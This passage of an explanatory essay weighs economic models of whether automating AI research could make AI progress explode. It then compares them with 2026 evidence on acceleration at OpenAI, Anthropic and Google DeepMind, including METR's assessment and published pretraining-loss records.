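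The simulation also limits how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10^28 FLOP, compared with roughly 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty in both figures, that leaves room for 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They add another 4 to 10 because human learning is far from ideal. People see little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and brains face physical constraints that computers don't. The total limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, an assumption they call a massive uncertainty.

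As software approaches this limit, the returns fall by the same amount with each doubling until they reach zero. If they start at 1.2, as in the median case, they drop below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so software progress accelerates only briefly.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
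| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A "year's worth" of progress here means a recent year's progress from software and compute combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years' worth from software alone requires six years of software progress at the recent rate.

The first result doesn't require progress to keep accelerating. At the median initial speedup of 8, a company would get four years' worth of overall progress in one year if the pace stayed constant. The returns have to be high enough to prevent a quick slowdown, but they don't have to exceed 1. Getting ten years' worth into one year usually requires sustained acceleration, which is why its probability is much lower.

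Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which companies must retrain their models from scratch and use part of each software gain to shorten the training. The chances barely changed. But training times can keep falling in this version, so it does not address Ord's point about a minimum generation time.

### Feedback through hardware and the economy

The loop is stronger if it extends beyond software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which advances and automation in one field make research in others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

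A simple case shows why a network makes the threshold easier to cross. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and companies can install better chips immediately. AI labour is then proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, and the condition becomes:

returns to labour in software + returns to labour in chips > 1

The returns to software in the Cobb-Douglas example are 0.9, so chips would need to add only a little more than 0.1 to bring the total above 1. Historically, ideas for better chips have become harder to find quite slowly, which suggests that chips could add much more.

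In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. They report that this result holds even when there are tasks AI cannot yet do, provided that automation spreads quickly enough.

This result doesn't show that software progress could explode on its own, since the result also relies on other technologies and growing investment. The extra feedback is also slower in practice. Better software can go back into research almost at once, but Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The network model is therefore most relevant if the software loop is slightly too weak to sustain itself. Progress might then slow for a while before accelerating as new chips arrive.

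### Tadepalli's two conditions

Most of these models begin with fully automated research. Tadepalli instead asks whether progress can sustain itself while people still do some of the tasks. This requires improvements in both efficiency (how much research AI does per chip) and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do).

Tadepalli assumes that every 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks left to humans by μ%. The number of humans and chips stays fixed, and σ measures how well one research task can replace another. An explosion then requires both of these to exceed 1:

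efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / [(1 − σ)β]

If efficiency improves but the share of tasks AI can do stays fixed, the remaining human tasks limit research effort. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. This limit keeps rising if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks rapidly.

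Improving capability alone also can't sustain acceleration, but for a different reason. Learning new tasks doesn't increase the number of AI systems, so the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more of the work. Total research effort can never exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour. Efficiency gains increase that supply, much as population growth does in Jones's model of the economy.

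Tadepalli estimates r, the efficiency returns, at 1.07. The capability condition takes more steps to check because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts with the recent growth in METR's task lengths and attributes 46% of it to software, then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much work is left. In the pattern fitted to those tasks, each doubling of the task length AI can handle lets it take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

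To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges based on published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Its growth rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while the other inputs together account for 24%. Progress never explodes in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it does in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

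Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The capability estimate is particularly indirect because METR's tasks test AI systems and don't record how researchers spend their time. The ranking of the two conditions is more convincing, since the estimated capability returns could fall by two-thirds and still be above 1.

The most important omission is experiment compute. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by attributing all past progress to research staff. If compute had a weight of 0.4 in research effort and grew fourfold a year, the same data would give returns to labour of about 0.5 instead of 1.07. Efficiency would then have to improve about twice as fast to meet the condition. Experiments that need less compute could make up some of the difference, but the 49% depends heavily on leaving out this bottleneck.

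### The sceptics' case and the replies to it

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that there is no sign of runaway acceleration, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He still expects very rapid progress.

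The last of these is true under the Jones equation whenever β is above zero, but an explosion is still possible if AI labour grows fast enough to supply the extra effort. The lack of acceleration is also weak evidence, because the paths in the earlier table take more than a year to separate. Naam's estimate of the feedback is a more serious challenge, but it relies on current data, from a time when people still do part of the research. The feedback should strengthen as AI takes over more of that work. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

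The model's parameter estimates are also tentative. In a research note, METR (2026) staff who worked on the model call them very loose and a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress, and Naam's conclusion depends on this effect. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, inference compute or experiments, and AI skills that help only with research. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

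Another objection is that the feedback weakens as it grows. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts more loss and repetition as companies add compute and agents. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", under which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In the equation, λ would fall as labour grows and β would rise as software improves, so a loop that met the condition at the start could fail it later. The tests with growing teams of agents give some support for the fall in λ.

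Experiments and training time are the other main obstacles. Eth and Davidson reply in their Forethought report that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past. If that continues, a company could run more experiments on the same chips and train each new generation faster. The loop would then belong in the last row of the first table instead of the second. Whether it does depends heavily on how many useful experiments can be small.

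A model's main training run can now take three months or more, but Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving the same model afterwards. They also expect data to constrain AI research less than fields such as biology, because AI agents can quickly test a change and learn from the result. How much either workaround can help is unknown.

Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, nevertheless consider an explosion consistent with the evidence. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, from 1.2 to 1.9, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if no other bottleneck emerged. Ho and Whitfill, however, divide these estimates by three to allow for experiment compute, which puts all of them below 1. Whether the tenfold rise happens therefore depends on how much experiment compute limits progress, which the calculation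 leaves out.

### Why returns near 1 make small changes decisive

Let r* stand for x × r, the returns that remain after allowing for compute. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(β(r* − 1)), so as A increases, growth speeds up if r* is above 1 and slows down if r* is below 1. The table uses the example's β of 1/3 and initial growth of 3.5-fold a year.

| Effective returns, r* | Change in pace | Software gain needed | Time needed |
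|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves | 64× | 4.8 years |
| 0.9 | Halves | 1 billion × | 24 years |
| 1.0 | Stays the same | – | – |
| 1.1 | Doubles | 1 billion × | 12 years |
| 1.5 | Doubles | 64× | 2.4 years |
| 2.0 | Doubles | 8× | 1.2 years |

Many of the disputed assumptions can move r* above or below 1. With central values for every input, Tadepalli estimates the weaker of the two returns at 1.07. This would fall below 1 if efficiency grew about 7% more slowly, and a modest correction for scale-dependent gains could have that effect. The median across his random draws is 0.99, though he considers the difference between the two figures meaningless given the data.

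This also explains why the simulations give probabilities near one-half. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%, and 49% of Tadepalli's draws are explosive. A wide range of estimates centred close to the threshold puts roughly half of the cases on each side. The similar percentages reflect how little is known about r*, rather than two independent findings that the odds are even.

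Whether r* is above or below 1 determines whether progress eventually explodes or fades, but if r* is close to 1, this makes little difference over the next few years. At 0.9 or 1.1, progress stays nearly exponential until software has improved by many orders of magnitude, and by then software may have reached its limits. An initial jump in labour that made progress eight times as fast would divide all the times in the table by eight. With r* at 0.9, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself, but the pace would then take three years to halve, and software would improve a billionfold in that time.

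## Do the records of AI companies in 2026 fit the equation?

Evidence that appeared in autumn 2026 suggests that progress was speeding up at OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google reported no acceleration. Comparing these records with the equation means working out how much extra research labour each would require, and whether something other than labour could have produced the result.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

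Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting unseen text after its main training run. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of this loss and proposed it as a common measure for developers. He acknowledged that publishing the record shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

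When effective compute grows at a constant rate, loss normally falls more slowly as it nears its floor. If the scaling curve did not change, effective compute must therefore have been growing at least seven times as fast as before. With the worked example's parameters and no change in compute, making software progress seven times as fast would require about 700 times the research labour. No company has reported an increase close to that, so extra labour is very unlikely to explain the whole break.

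A slow starting rate explains much of the speed-up. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. Loss fell about as much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as along the whole of METR's first line, which spans more than three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training stages. From GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that average.

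The measurements may also be less comparable than they look. OpenAI says the test sample is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the record doesn't correct for this, and the newer tokens are longer and so harder to predict, it understates the progress made before 2026.

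Pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). In December, Anthropic's loss curve was published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which raised the same limitation. That curve also falls over time.

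The equation also needs the compute used to train each model, which a graph of loss against release date doesn't show. Without it, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the fall in loss came from better software and how much from bigger training runs.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report that gives the main figures.

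METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

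Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

Outsiders can examine the trend in AECI, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

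Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, overall progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

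### Google's report of no overall acceleration

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. AI was automating some components of the research, but people remained involved.

This finding is compatible with AI giving researchers considerable help. In the worked example, doubling effective labour makes software progress 23% faster. Slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs, and that part doesn't speed up, so overall progress becomes only 11% faster. On a general capability index, a trend whose slope rose by 11% would look almost straight. Google's result therefore counts against a tenfold increase in effective labour, but hardly at all against a twofold one.

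### From the observed pace to the implied labour

In the worked example, λ(1−γ) is 0.3, so if compute stays on its old path, N times the labour makes software progress N^0.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes:

N = 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10

METR's doubling, however, refers to overall progress. If training compute keeps growing as before, all of the acceleration has to come from software. In the worked example, software would have to improve 3.1 times as fast to double the overall pace. That would take about 44 times the labour, compared with ten times to double the pace of software progress alone. The calculation assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

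Cotra makes a similar calculation but gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. She estimates that software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because METR's figures are uncertain. With equal weights, the required increase in labour is the square of the speedup, or 4- to 9-fold.

Her exponent of 0.5 is higher than the worked example's 0.3 mainly because she imagines the same researchers working ten times faster. Speeding researchers up doesn't lead them to duplicate each other's work the way adding more researchers does. The right exponent depends on whether AI makes researchers faster or acts more like extra staff, and AI probably does some of both.

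| Change in overall pace | Source of the estimate | Software pace needed | Labour needed, exponent 0.3 | Labour needed, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | METR's lowest alternative | 1.2× | 1.9× | 1.5× |
| 1.4× | Models from all developers | 1.8× | 8× | 3.4× |
| 1.9× | METR's main estimate | 2.9× | 35× | 8× |
| 2.9× | METR's highest alternative | 5.0× | 210× | 25× |

These amounts are enough only at the start, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. To keep software improving at twice its old rate in the worked example, labour would have to be ten times its old trend at first, 20 times after six months and 40 times after a year. Cotra also allows for this effect and estimates that the uplift at Anthropic is now perhaps tenfold.

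### How the reported uplift compares

Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold uplift from internal models, according to Cotra. In the equation, 12 times the labour initially makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3, and 2.2 times as fast with 0.5. Both results fall within METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8, so the staff reports and METR's range are consistent with each other and with the equation.

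The agreement is less impressive because the 12-fold figure is not a measurement. An earlier Anthropic survey put the uplift at about fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises that survey for mostly capturing "vibes" and having no clear link to any particular definition of uplift. The essay considers the possibility that Anthropic expects overall progress to double only when the survey reaches 40-fold. That is close to the 44-fold figure in the worked example, but a survey answer of 40 does not necessarily mean 40 times the labour.

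Counts of code are firmer but less relevant evidence. Engineers at Anthropic contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the newer code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree. An uplift of 2 would raise the overall pace by only 11% to 20%, so if the true uplift is near Kwa's lower bound, labour can't explain most of what METR found.

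For a 12-fold uplift, AI would also have to take over 92% of the job, even if it did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Results from October 2026 make such a large share hard to believe for the creative part of research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars in GPU time. However, researchers may spend most of their time implementing and testing ideas, and a test of invention is weak evidence of how well AI does those tasks.

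### Explanations other than labour

The simplest alternative explanation is faster growth in training compute. In the worked example, compute growth would have to rise from fourfold to about 56-fold a year to double the overall pace. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

A single unusually large model could still produce a temporary bump. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests it was about five times as large. In the worked example, five times the usual compute would bring forward about seven months of progress, or more if the gains from known algorithms grow with scale. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by a slope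 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data well. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but if there was a jump, explaining the rest of the acceleration requires about half as much labour as explaining all of it without one, at an exponent of 0.3.

Stored-up discoveries would explain OpenAI's record particularly well. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. The loss curve bent at almost exactly that time. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the accumulated ideas and then used chips it already had, loss would drop steeply without any unusual increase in labour. gw treats this as the hypothesis that any alternative must improve on. It fits the timing and the flat stretch beforehand, and it is more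 plausible than a 700-fold increase in labour.

Anthropic's acceleration may have a similar history. In a later addition to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist responds to METR's report by comparing each company's capability scores over time. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company shows only one doubling, so Anthropic's could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year after OpenAI's.

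METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers because a company that is catching up can accelerate without the whole field doing so. METR also thinks non-AI factors mattered more in late 2025. It disagrees about the months since then, but most of its reasons are redacted. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration, and AI labour may have kept it going.

Better data could have contributed to the progress at both companies. In their small-scale experiments, Patel and Han found larger gains from data than from model design. The equation already counts data as part of A, but a company can buy data from contractors as well as discover better ways to produce it. Attributing the gains from a large data purchase to research labour would make the implied uplift too high. OpenAI's test could also overstate progress, because training on more code like the company's own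 would lower the measured loss by more than it improved the model overall.

Finally, an index can accelerate even if A does not. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated on several measures around when reasoning models appeared, but a measure based on unusual machine-learning tasks showed a single straight trend. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, so recent reinforcement learning may not have prepared them for it. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to train on. Progress on those tasks could double while the efficiency of research as a whole improves much less.

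### Why a year of data is too short

If Anthropic's effective labour had jumped 44-fold at once and then grown only at its old rate, the overall pace in the worked example would have doubled immediately. It would then have fallen as ideas got harder to find, to 1.6 times its old value after six months and 1.4 times after a year. The pace would have averaged 1.6 times its old value over that year, compared with 2.0 times for a permanent doubling. METR's range includes both averages, so it is too wide to distinguish the two cases.

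OpenAI's record covers even less time after the break, about nine months. OpenAI also released the models in quick succession, and several may contain the same few improvements.

In practice, AI labour grows gradually as each new model helps researchers more than the last, and this can hide how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's conclusion that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. A steady pace of progress could mean that diminishing returns are weak, or that they are strong but labour has been growing fast enough to offset them. An outsider would need monthly figures for both effective labour and progress to tell which is true.

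Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the equation, acceleration can sustain itself on fixed hardware only if effective returns are above 1. A doubled pace doesn't show that they are, because a large enough increase in labour would double the pace even with returns well below 1. Later data should distinguish the two cases, since two years after a one-off jump, overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast as before, whereas compounding improvements would have made it more than twice as fast.
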